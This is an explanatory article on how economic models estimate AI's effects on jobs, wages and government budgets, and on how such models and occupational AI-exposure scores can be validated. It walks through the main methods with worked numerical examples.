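# How to Validate Economic Models of AI's Effects on Jobs and Public Finances

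## What do these models project, and what does it mean to validate one?

Economic models of AI are sets of equations or computer programs that turn assumptions about the technology into projections of jobs, wages, growth and government budgets. Banks, universities, think tanks, official agencies and AI companies build them, and politicians and campaigners quote the results. Validating a model means gathering evidence on how accurate those results are likely to be.

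Estimates circulating in late 2026 differ. Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, with slower hiring reducing employment by a further 3%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. Third Way, a US think tank, describes a much smaller effect, with real GDP about 1.9% higher by 2035 and federal debt about $435 billion lower. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the country can grow its way out of its debt. Wolfers (2026), in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, disagrees, even allowing for the productivity boom that AI's advocates promise. The director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress, also doubts that growth alone would be enough. *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone* (Ma, 2026) reports that growth would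 have to reach 5 to 6% a year to stabilize the debt on its own, compared with the 3% Bessent has in mind.

Each of these claims rests on a model, sometimes a very small one. On a Goldman Sachs podcast recorded in June 2026, the bank's economist Joseph Briggs explained the 9% figure. He assumes that AI will raise productivity by 15% once firms have fully adopted it, then applies a historical elasticity. This is the share of workers that a technology-driven productivity gain of a given size has tended to displace. The result is 9% of US workers, or 15 million people over ten years, which implies an elasticity of about 0.6. In August 2025, Briggs and a colleague had started from the same 15% and arrived at 6 to 7%. If the method stayed the same, the increase came from a higher estimate of the historical elasticity.

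### The chain from AI to the public finances

Most of the models treat a job as a bundle of tasks. *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide for general readers to a model by economists at the AI company Anthropic, uses a nurse's day as its example. AI might chart a patient's vital signs or order the ward's supplies on its own, help the nurse draft discharge instructions, and play no part in bathing patients. The models' projections start from what AI can do in each task.

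Adoption comes next, and it can lag far behind capability. Neil Thompson of MIT, on the same Goldman podcast, pointed out that a system able to do a task still needs access to the right information, such as private medical records, and has to be worth its running costs. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, AI is capable of half of all knowledge work by 2030, yet people still do most knowledge-work tasks without it.

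It is hard to predict whether firms' demand for labour will rise or fall once they adopt AI. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of a taxi driver's job, knowing the routes, and Thompson noted that wages fell while the number of drivers rose. Spell-checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading, leaving fewer proofreaders, who earned more. A model therefore needs assumptions about how far AI replaces people in a task, how far it helps them with it, and how many new tasks it creates.

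These models also project output and wages. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's guide, works through three cases. In the most extreme, US GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI. Pay in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, and pay in all other occupations is 34% higher. The share of national income that goes to workers drops from 60% to 45%.

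The final link is to taxes and spending. Governments tax wages and profits and support people out of work, so how much the same growth helps the budget depends on who earns the money and how many people lose their jobs. Third Way cites an estimate by the Budget Lab at Yale that AI could cut the annual deficit by 1.6 percentage points of GDP, or by 0.8 points once the model allows for possible labour-market effects. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, assume a once-in-a-generation productivity shock and find a larger gain, about 5 points of GDP by 2036. Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, puts that gain at $2.2 trillion. Harris and colleagues found that more than half of it could disappear because of side effects of AI, such as longer lifespans.

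Few models cover the whole chain from AI capability to the public budget. Estimates of which jobs AI could affect cover only the beginning. Goldman's calculation starts in the middle, because its 15% figure already includes a judgement about capability and adoption. Korinek and colleagues model the steps from capability to wages and unemployment, but not the budget. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) takes the economic changes as given (faster productivity growth, more inequality, displaced workers, a larger share of income for capital) and traces how each combination affects federal debt. Evidence for one link doesn't test the others, and a debt projection can depend on all of them.

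### Exposure and displacement

Exposure and displacement, two quantities near the start of the chain, are easy to confuse. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Displacement means workers losing jobs, or employers leaving jobs unfilled, because AI does the work. Exposure describes only potential, and it isn't firmly measured. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* describes exposure scores as "conjecture".

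The gap between the two can be large even within one study. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a Goldman paper that estimated AI could automate 25% of US work hours but would displace 6 to 7% of jobs. Headlines often lose this distinction. Researchers at MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory matched the skills of 151 million simulated workers against what AI systems could do and arrived at 11.7%. Fortune (2025) ran the result under a headline about AI replacing nearly 12% of the workforce, and explained further down that the figure reflected technical capability and economic feasibility and did not predict job losses.

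Some displacement figures count everyone who has to change jobs, while others count only the net loss of jobs. Goldman's 9% is a gross figure over ten years. Briggs expects new work to reabsorb those workers, and expects unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any year. On the same podcast, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu put job losses over the next five years at "less than two to four percent", but he was talking about net losses, so both estimates could turn out right.

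### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast states what the forecaster expects to happen. Briggs calls his 15% a forecast. A projection is an estimate that holds if certain assumptions hold. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, explains that its ten-year figures for some 800 occupations are "not intended to be a forecast of what the future will be". They describe what would happen if, among other things, productivity and technology kept advancing at roughly their historical pace. The bureau notes that AI might break that assumption.

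A scenario is an illustrative path with no probability attached, and Korinek and colleagues attach none to theirs. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, reported that overall unemployment reaches 4.6% in the middle scenario and nearly 12% in the extreme one. Anyone who cites the 12% as what Anthropic expects is treating an illustration as a forecast. The unemployment rate also depends on which workers are counted, since nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in the same extreme scenario.

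All three usually need a baseline, the projected path without the change being studied. In the CBO's baseline, federal debt rises from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056. Columbia Gorge News reported that Dynan and colleagues modelled four AI scenarios, which readers can compare with that baseline.

### How an estimate can miss when the model is sound

Suppose a household uses a spreadsheet to estimate next year's electricity bill. In June it buys an electric car, and the bill comes in far above the estimate. The spreadsheet may still be good, because its estimate was for what the household would pay if it kept living as it did when the estimate was made.

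Most policy models answer "what if" questions of this kind. The National Research Council's *Improving Information for Social Policy Decisions* (1991), an expert panel's review of the models US agencies used to cost welfare and tax changes, calls such estimates conditional. They are hard to check because legislators may never enact the policy, which leaves no outcome to compare with the estimate. If they do enact it, the economy may have changed in the meantime, making it hard to tell whether an error came from the model or from the assumptions about the economy.

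Goldman multiplies a 15% productivity gain by an elasticity of 0.6 to get 9% displacement. Comparing that 9% directly with events could be misleading. If AI raised productivity by only 5% and displaced 3% of workers, the projection would be far off even though the elasticity was exactly right. If AI raised productivity by 5% but displaced 9% of workers, the projection would match events even though the productivity gain and the elasticity were both wrong. A fair test reruns the model with the conditions that actually occurred, then compares the result with events.

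Projections of AI's effects on jobs depend partly on whether there is a recession. Briggs found that US employment in routine jobs held steady in expansions and fell sharply in downturns. Across 25 occupations that past technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage-point rise in the national unemployment rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not try to anticipate business cycles, and Korinek and colleagues leave them out. A downturn in 2028 could make either set of projections look too optimistic, even if its treatment of AI were right.

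But if a modeller can always blame the assumptions, no outcome will ever count against the model. Conditional estimates can be tested only if the modeller states the conditions as numbers that others can replace later.

### The kinds of check

The spreadsheet also serves to explain the checks that modellers use, most of which the National Research Council set out in 1991.

Debugging checks whether the code does what its author intended. The household works out one month's bill by hand and compares it with the spreadsheet's result. A microsimulation model applies tax or benefit rules to a sample of people or households and adds up the results. To debug one, analysts pick a few families with complicated circumstances and follow their records through the program line by line. A model can pass these checks and still make wrong assumptions about how people behave.

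Corroboration compares a result with expert judgement or with another model. The household asks a neighbour in a similar house whether the total sounds right. This catches blunders, but the neighbour may share the household's misconceptions. Agreement between economic models of AI can be even weaker evidence. Korinek and colleagues set their three scenarios to correspond broadly to the range of published predictions, so the closeness of their middle scenario to Goldman's 2023 estimate of productivity growth does not independently support either.

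Sensitivity analysis swaps assumptions or components for plausible alternatives to see how much the result changes. For example, a household can redo its budget assuming a harsh winter instead of a mild one. In 2025 Goldman gave a range of 3% to 14% around its central displacement estimate of 6 to 7%, which is more informative than the central estimate alone. A wide range shows that the choice of assumptions matters, but not which assumptions are correct.

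Variance estimation measures how much a result would change with a different random sample. If the household based its estimate on thirty daily meter readings, it can draw thirty readings at random from those thirty, allowing repeats, recalculate the bill, and do this a thousand times to see how widely the answers vary. This method, called the bootstrap, also works on microsimulation models, resampling families instead of meter readings. The panel suspected, though, that sampling may be the least important source of error in such models, so a narrow range from a bootstrap can make a projection look more reliable than it is.

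External validation compares a model's output with what happened, or with independent records. It is the only check that measures total error directly, but the results come after the decision has been made. For projections that run to 2030 or 2036, most results are not yet available.

Backcasting avoids part of the delay by running the current model on a past period whose outcome is known. The household enters last year's weather and prices into this year's spreadsheet and compares the result with last year's bill. But whoever built the spreadsheet had probably seen that bill and may have adjusted the formulas to fit it.

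Even a close match shows skill only if the model beats a naive benchmark, which is a simple rule such as "the same as last year" for the electricity bill. If the spreadsheet's forecast misses by $60 and the simple rule misses by $40, the spreadsheet has shown no skill. For employment, the rule might be that every occupation keeps its present share of jobs.

### Why differences are safer than levels

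A household believes it uses 3,000 units of electricity a year. It expects to pay $900 at 30 cents a unit, or $810 on a rival tariff of 27 cents, a saving of $90. It actually uses 3,300 units, so the true costs are $990 and $891, and the true saving is $99. Its estimate of the current bill was off by $90, but its estimate of the saving was off by only $9, because the same mistake about consumption affected both bills and largely cancelled out in the difference.

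Policy models work the same way when they compare a reform with current law. A survey that misses some poor families will understate the cost of both, and the difference suffers less. Sampling error behaves similarly. For two estimates A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard error, and Cov is the covariance, which is large when the two move together. If each estimate has a standard error of 10 and their correlation is 0.95, the variance of the difference is 100 + 100 − 190 = 10, and its standard error is about 3. *Testing the statistical significance of microsimulation results*, a technical note, makes this point with the warning that it holds generally and not always. The 1991 panel also expected differences to be the safer estimates, but did not run the comparison that would have tested it, as the National Academies text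 of its experiment acknowledges.

The mistake cancels only if it affects both totals by about the same amount. If the rival tariff doubled its price above 3,200 units, the household's wrong guess would change one total much more than the other. An entirely new programme has no existing version to subtract, so a model must project its full cost, and errors in that projection don't cancel. If a government promised $10,000 to every worker whom AI displaces, the bill would be $150 billion at Goldman's 9%, or 15 million people, and $50 billion at 3%, the bottom of the bank's 2025 range.

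The effect of AI is the difference between a path with AI and a baseline without it. When Korinek and colleagues report GDP 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher in 2030, errors in their assumptions about ordinary growth affect both paths and mostly cancel out, but errors in their assumptions about AI affect only one path and so carry directly into the result. No one will observe the 2030 economy without AI, whereas an agency estimating the cost of a change to an existing benefit can at least look up what the current version costs.

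## How are estimates of jobs exposed to AI, or displaced by it, built?

Researchers build nearly all exposure estimates from O*NET, the US government's database of the tasks, skills and abilities each occupation involves. They judge which of those entries AI could handle, average the judgements into one score per occupation, and use employment figures to work out how many people hold jobs that score above a chosen threshold. Estimating displacement also requires accounting for what AI costs, how customers respond to lower prices and what employers do with the time saved.

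### Frey and Osborne's 47%

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment. The figure is widely quoted and predates ChatGPT by nine years.

Frey and Osborne first read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations with a group of machine-learning researchers. They gave an occupation a 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming enough data were available, and a 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

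To extend the labels to other occupations, they described each occupation by its scores on nine O*NET variables for things that machines were bad at. Three concern physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped workspaces), two creativity (originality and fine arts), and four dealing with people (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others).

Frey and Osborne then trained a Gaussian process classifier on the 70 labelled lists. This statistical method looks for a smooth pattern linking the numbers to the labels, so that occupations with similar numbers get similar results. It gives every occupation a score f and converts the score to a probability:

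P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. An occupation unlike any of the 70 labelled ones stays close to 0.5, because the labels provide no information about it. The researchers calculated probabilities for 702 occupations, which accounted for 138 million jobs.

Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as high-risk if its estimated probability of automation was above 0.7 and low-risk if it was below 0.3. Adding up employment in each group gave 47% at high risk, 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk. The 47% depends on the 0.7 threshold, because an occupation with 100,000 workers adds all of them to the high-risk total at a probability of 0.72 and none at 0.68.

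To test the classifier, the researchers trained it on half of the labelled occupations and checked it against the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the classifier can reproduce the researchers' own labels from the nine variables. It isn't external validation because, as they acknowledged, nobody can tell whether a label is right until computers have taken over the occupation.

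Frey and Osborne described the high-risk jobs as potentially automatable over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, and they left out wages, equipment prices, regulation and public resistance.

Some assumptions behind earlier estimates are out of date. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization (ILO), notes that experts at the time expected creative, social and non-routine cognitive work to stay beyond AI's reach, whereas writing and analysis now score as highly exposed. Giving a whole occupation a single label also hides the mix of tasks within it. According to *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025), this leads to a substantial overestimate of how much work machines could automate.

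### Matching AI to abilities and patents

Another method scores the abilities a job requires instead of labelling the job. Felten, Raj and Seamans, in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, introduced the AI Occupational Exposure measure (AIOE) in 2021. They took ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, and the 52 abilities that O*NET uses to describe occupations, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. Crowd-workers rated how closely each application relates to each ability, and the researchers added up the ten ratings to get an exposure score for each ability. An occupation's AIOE is the weighted average

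AIOE = Σ (A × L × I) ÷ Σ (L × I),

where the sums run over the 52 abilities, A is the ability's exposure score, L is how prevalent the ability is in the occupation, and I is how important it is.

In a simplified example, a job requires only two abilities. Oral comprehension has an AI exposure score of 8 and a weight (level × importance, or L × I) of 20, while arm-hand steadiness has a score of 2 and a weight of 5. The job's AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE) score is the weighted average, (160 + 10) ÷ 25 = 6.8. Swapping the weights lowers it to 3.2. AIOE scores rank occupations by exposure. They don't measure the share of a job's tasks that are exposed, and a score of 6.8 is meaningful only in comparison with other occupations' scores.

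After ChatGPT's release, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) recalculated the index in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, setting every application except language modelling to zero. The new scores correlated at 0.979 with the old ones, but the most exposed occupation changed from genetic counsellors to telemarketers. AI might replace telemarketers with bots or give them useful prompts during calls. Felten, Raj and Seamans chose the word "exposure" because it covers both possibilities.

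Other researchers use patents to avoid relying on opinions about AI. The ILO brief describes a method that picks out AI patents by keywords such as "neural network", extracts verb–noun pairs from their titles, and counts how often the same pairs appear in O*NET's task descriptions. But many patented inventions never reach the market, and companies don't patent many important AI systems.

### Counting the tasks a language model could speed up

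The most influential scores rate tasks. A team led by OpenAI, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked whether a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. They sorted tasks into three groups:

- No exposure: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- Direct exposure: a chatbot alone can halve the time.
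- Exposure through software: a chatbot alone can't halve the time, but software built on top of the model could.

For "GPTs are GPTs", people familiar with AI rated O*NET's 2,087 general work activities and some of its 19,265 specific tasks, and GPT-4 rated the tasks separately using a similar rubric. The paper doesn't treat either set of ratings as the truth, and notes that the human raters knew the technology but not most of the occupations.

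They then added up the ratings in three ways. The lowest total, alpha, counts only directly exposed tasks. The highest, zeta, also counts tasks exposed through software. Beta counts those tasks at half weight to allow for the extra investment they need.

Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks of equal weight. A chatbot alone can halve the time needed for 6 of them, additional software could halve it for another 8, and the remaining 6 are not exposed.

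| Measure | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 6 ÷ 20 | 30% |
| Beta | (6 + 0.5 × 8) ÷ 20 | 50% |
| Zeta | (6 + 8) ÷ 20 | 70% |

Estimates of how much of the workforce is exposed to AI depend heavily on how they weight tasks that need additional software built on a language model. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 3% of US workers had at least roughly half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone. The share rose to 19% when tasks needing additional software counted at half weight, and to as much as 49% when they counted fully. Anyone quoting one of these figures should also give the weight used.

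An occupation's exposure score also depends on how much weight each task gets. O*NET marks tasks as core or supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues counted core tasks double in their occupation averages. If half of the 20 tasks are core, the total weight is 30. Alpha is then 40% if all 6 directly exposed tasks are core, and 20% if all 6 are supplemental. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) lists other ways researchers have weighted tasks, including by an AI model's estimate of how long each task takes and by how often workers say they do it.

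Halving the time is an arbitrary cutoff, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged. For the UK, Henseke and colleagues lowered the cutoff to a 25% time saving and counted only savings beyond those from existing software. They used workers' own ratings of how important each activity was to their jobs, so two people in the same occupation could have different scores. By this measure, 94% of UK jobs had some exposure in 2023–24, but only 13% scored above one half.

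The American scores also describe the technology only as it was in early 2023. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Exposure Scores* that policy studies still relied on them three years later, often without repeating the limits their creators had stated. Updating the ratings would help, but Lund and colleagues argue that even updated ratings would be "signals, not forecasts".

### Measuring what people use AI for

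Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, used data on how people use Anthropic's Claude models to build a score for each occupation, called observed exposure. They matched Claude usage from August and November 2025 to O*NET tasks. A task counts as covered if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as exposed, directly or through software, and it appears often enough in work-related use. Automated use, where Claude does the task itself, gets full weight, and use that helps a person do the task gets half. The occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

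In the 20-task occupation, suppose people use Claude often enough to count on 5 of the 14 exposed tasks, automating 2 and getting help with 3. If all the tasks take the same amount of time, observed exposure is (2 + 0.5 × 3) ÷ 20 = 17.5%, well below even alpha.

Real occupations have similar gaps. In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered 33%. Computer programmers had the highest score of any occupation, at 75%, while 30% of US workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledged that every step involved judgement calls, such as how much usage is enough and how much more automation should count than assistance. They found that varying these choices barely changed the ranking of occupations. This sensitivity analysis covers the ranking, and the scores themselves could still change.

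Neither usage nor the earlier ratings show whether the AI did the task well. In a separate January 2026 report, Anthropic also weighted the tasks in each job by how often Claude succeeded at them.

Microsoft's score includes success from the start. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analysed 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, once for the user's goal and once for what the chatbot did. If someone asks how to fix a printer, for example, the goal is repairing equipment, but the chatbot's activity is explaining how. For each side, the occupation's score is

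score = Σ [f ≥ 0.0005] × c × s × w,

where the sum runs over the occupation's activities. The bracket equals 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of usage (f), and 0 otherwise. The letter c is the share of conversations in which the chatbot completed the task, s is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and w is the activity's importance in the occupation. The final score averages the two sides.

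An activity with a weight of 0.2, a completion rate of 80% and a scope share of 50% adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08 to an occupation's score, but it adds nothing if its usage is just below the threshold. Tomlinson and colleagues chose the threshold to minimize the number of occupations with all or none of their activities above it, which makes the scores good for comparing occupations. Media and communication workers score 0.38, while home health aides and nursing assistants score 0.04, so the first group's work overlaps more with what people do on Copilot. These scores don't mean that AI can do 38% of the first group's work and 4% of the second's.

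Usage-based scores depend on who uses the product as well as what it can do. Microsoft's scores rose over the nine months mainly because people tried more kinds of tasks. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) points out that usage can severely understate what AI could do in industries that are slow to adopt it.

Massenkoff and McCrory combine ratings with usage. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) argues that a hybrid score cannot serve as independent evidence of adoption, because theoretical exposure is part of it.

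### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics combines the scores

On 27 August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published exposure categories for 831 occupations alongside its ten-year job projections in *Employment Projections* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes the method, which combines five sources. The three theoretical sources are the AIOE, the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and a study that applied their rubric using an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other two use observed data from Anthropic and Microsoft.

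The five scores have different units, so BLS converts each one to a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score. Where a rank is missing, as it was for 211 of 4,155 entries, BLS predicts it from the other sources and the occupation's broad group. It then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two observed ranks. An occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90 and observed ranks of 0.40 and 0.70 gets medians of 0.80 and 0.55. Finally, a clustering algorithm groups occupations with similar pairs of medians into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

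The categories show only how occupations compare with one another. If every occupation's scores doubled, the ranks and categories would stay the same. The five sources behind the categories are also not fully independent, since three of them use the rubric or ratings of Eloundou and colleagues.

BLS cautions that the categories don't forecast employment, wages or productivity, or estimate how likely employers are to adopt AI or how many workers it will replace. Employment won't necessarily fall in jobs with high exposure, and could still fall in those with low exposure. The categories also don't distinguish AI that does the work from AI that helps someone do it. BLS adds that its theoretical sources assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier, and that its usage data may overrepresent early adopters.

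### From exposure to displacement

An estimate of displacement has to account for what happens after AI speeds up a task. Goldman Sachs uses its historical elasticity for this, and so assumes that AI will affect employment much as earlier technologies did. The alternative is to model the steps between the faster task and the change in employment.

In the earlier example, an occupation has 20 tasks, 14 of them exposed. If all 20 tasks take the same amount of time, and employers use AI on 8 of the 14 and halve the time those 8 take, they save half of 40% of the working day, or 20%. The same output then needs 80% of the hours, so output per hour rises by 25% (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25).

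Now suppose that labour is the only cost and that employers pass all the savings on to customers, so prices fall by 20%. How much more customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage increase in sales for each 1% cut in price. (Goldman's historical elasticity is a different quantity.) With a constant elasticity ε, sales grow by a factor of 1.25^ε. Since each worker produces 1.25 times as much, employment changes by a factor of

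1.25^ε ÷ 1.25 = 1.25^(ε − 1).

At an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls by about 11%. At 1 it doesn't change, and at 1.5 it rises by about 12%. Exposure is the same in all three cases, so we can't predict from exposure alone whether an occupation will shrink or grow.

The number of bank tellers rose after cash machines took over one of their core tasks, as Tomlinson and colleagues recount. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more time on customer relationships. Tomlinson and colleagues warn against inferring job losses from their own scores, even for occupations where the AI performs much of the work itself.

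The assumption about prices matters as much as the one about demand. If employers keep half of the savings as profit, or spend half on AI subscriptions, prices fall by only 10%. Employment is then multiplied by 0.8 ÷ 0.9^ε.

| Price elasticity of demand | Employment if prices fall 20% | Employment if prices fall 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −11% | −16% |
| 1.0 | no change | −11% |
| 1.5 | +12% | −6% |

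At an elasticity of 1.5, this change alone turns a gain in jobs into a loss. Henseke and colleagues argue that AI may displace workers quickly because it is cheap and easy to adopt, while extra demand from lower prices arrives slowly and uncertainly. An occupation could therefore shrink for several years even if demand is elastic enough for it to grow eventually.

**Adoption costs.** The calculation assumed that employers would use AI on 8 of the 14 exposed tasks, but whether they do depends on the cost. If a task takes an hour of a worker's time at $30 and AI halves that time, the employer saves $15. If running the system and checking its output costs $18 per task, the employer has no reason to use it, yet the task still counts as directly exposed. The same system might be worth buying where the worker earns $50 an hour and the saving is $25. Exposure scores don't include wages or prices,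 and the half weight that beta gives to tasks needing additional software is only a rough allowance for the extra investment.

**Bundled tasks.** A job's tasks often depend on one another. Suppose a building surveyor can write reports in half the time, but travel still limits the surveyor to one site a day. Faster reports don't produce more surveys, so the firm needs the same number of surveyors. Anthropic's report discusses three views of this problem. In the first, known as the O-ring model, employment might not change until AI has reached every task in the job. In the second, high average exposure reduces demand for workers, but less so when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. The third considers how much expertise the remaining tasks require. For simplicity, Massenkoff and McCrory assumed that the effects would be greatest where average exposure is highest. All five of BLS's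 sources treat an occupation's tasks or abilities as independent.

**New tasks.** AI also creates work, such as checking what it produces. If checking takes up 5% of the original working time, the example occupation needs 85% of its former hours for the same output instead of 80%. If customers receive the full savings, employment falls by about 8% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises by about 8% at 1.5. Both changes are smaller than they would be without the checking.

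Tomlinson and colleagues point out that most people today work in occupations that new technologies created in the past 100 years. New occupations are harder to include in estimates because O*NET lists only the tasks of existing ones. A modeller who wants to count future occupations has to assume how many jobs they will provide.

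## Do exposure scores agree with one another, and do they measure AI?

A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable, because its readings are consistent, but not valid, because they are wrong. Exposure scores can be unreliable or invalid, and their validity is harder to check because nobody can observe exposure directly. Social scientists use the term construct validity for whether a measure captures the thing in its name. *Who Counts as Exposed?* points out that researchers have to demonstrate the validity of an exposure score, not assume it.

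### Changing the rater

Many researchers now ask a language model to rate tasks for exposure. To test how much the choice of model matters, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 apply the time-halving rubric of Eloundou and colleagues to the same O*NET tasks. Agreement on the labels was as low as 57%, and the share of the average job's tasks rated as exposed ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model.

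The gap is even wider for high-risk jobs. One model rated 3% of occupations as high risk and another rated 51%, according to *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the study from Yin's university, Northwestern. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. Lund and colleagues note in their review of exposure scores that the models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work. They agreed more on purely physical and purely linguistic work, where the answer is fairly obvious.

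Yin and her co-authors then used each model's scores in the same difference-in-differences analysis, which compares employment changes in more exposed jobs or places with changes in less exposed ones over the same period. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on which model's scores were used. For counties, one model's scores produced a statistically significant fall in employment, while another's produced a rise that was not statistically significant. Yin's summary in IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), describes this as a reversal from predicted losses to predicted gains, but the second result is closer to finding no effect.

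### Why the error doesn't simply shrink the estimates

Measurement error is often fairly harmless. Suppose a score equals a job's true exposure, E, plus random noise, u, that has nothing to do with the job. This is classical measurement error. It blurs the difference between exposed and unexposed jobs, so the estimated effect of exposure is the true effect multiplied by

Var(E) ÷ (Var(E) + Var(u)),

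which is always less than 1. If the variance of the noise is a ninth of the variance of true exposure, the estimate is 90% of the true effect. A researcher who finds an effect can then reasonably assume that the real one is at least as large.

Language models don't make random errors of this kind. A model that rates supervisory work generously will tend to do so for every supervisory job. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, derive what happens when the error is related to true exposure. They did this for scores built from chatbot logs, but the algebra applies to any score. Write the score as λE + v, where λ is how much the score rises when true exposure rises by one unit and v is leftover noise. The estimated effect is then the true effect multiplied by

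λκ ÷ (λ²κ + 1), where κ = Var(E) ÷ Var(v).

With κ = 9 and λ = 1, the multiplier is 0.9, as in the classical case. If the rater understates differences between jobs, so that λ = 0.5, the multiplier is 1.38 and the estimate is too large. If the rater exaggerates them, so that λ = 2, the multiplier is 0.49.

These multipliers are all positive, so they can't turn a loss into a gain, but the rater's errors can if they are related to something else that affects employment. Suppose a model overrates the AI exposure of jobs that people can do from home, and employment in those jobs rose for reasons unrelated to AI. The analysis would attribute the rise to AI exposure, and the rise could outweigh a real loss from AI.

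### AI exposure or desk work?

Exposure scores that agree with one another may still be measuring something other than AI. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compares three scores with indices of the cognitive and manual ability that 773 occupations require. The AIOE, which links applications of AI to human abilities, correlates at 0.85 with the cognitive index and −0.91 with the manual one. The GPT-4 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues correlate with the same indices at 0.70 and −0.83. These two scores correlate with each other at 0.86.

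Rai also found that a single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation among the AI applications behind the AIOE. That helps explain why Felten and colleagues got almost the same ranking when they kept only language modelling.

Occupations with high scores on either measure tend to pay more. When Rai controlled for cognitive content, the relationship reversed, and a much-cited divergence in wages before ChatGPT's release almost disappeared. Controlling for the routineness of the work made little difference. A third score, which Michael Webb built from AI patents in 2020, is almost uncorrelated with the other two (0.03 and −0.03) and only weakly related to cognitive content (0.13).

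A high correlation with cognitive content doesn't disqualify a score, because language models mostly do cognitive work and even a perfect measure of exposure to them would show it. But if researchers find weaker hiring in high-scoring occupations, the correlation makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that affected office work, such as higher interest rates. Rai recommends controlling for cognitive content, but this leaves only the small part of the score that cognitive content doesn't explain. Webb's score may avoid the problem only because patents cover different technologies, and Rai did not test its validity.

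*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that exposure scores measure something specific to AI. In its survey of British workers, those at the 75th percentile of exposure were about 23 percentage points more likely to report using AI software than those at the 25th, but no more likely to report using automated machinery. Accounting for workers' other digital tools cut the gap in AI use to 15 points, so about a third of it reflected digital work in general. Henseke and colleagues caution that workers' answers and language models' ratings may both reflect the same public discussion of which jobs use AI, which would make them agree even if both were wrong.

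### One company's users

The mix of users behind a usage-based score can differ greatly from the workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but, according to Yin and Ogut, account for 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude and 52% on the version that businesses build into their own software. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but generate 0.7% of conversations.

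Yin and Ogut assembled ten usage-based scores from Claude and Microsoft Copilot data and put each into the same analysis of 13.1 million US worker records from 2015 to 2024. The largest estimated fall in employment was 1.9 times the smallest. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered employment by 0.12 percentage points with the earliest consumer data from Claude and by 0.22 points with the latest. In all three Claude releases that included both consumer and business data, the consumer data gave negative estimates and the business data gave positive ones, although the positive estimates were not statistically significant.

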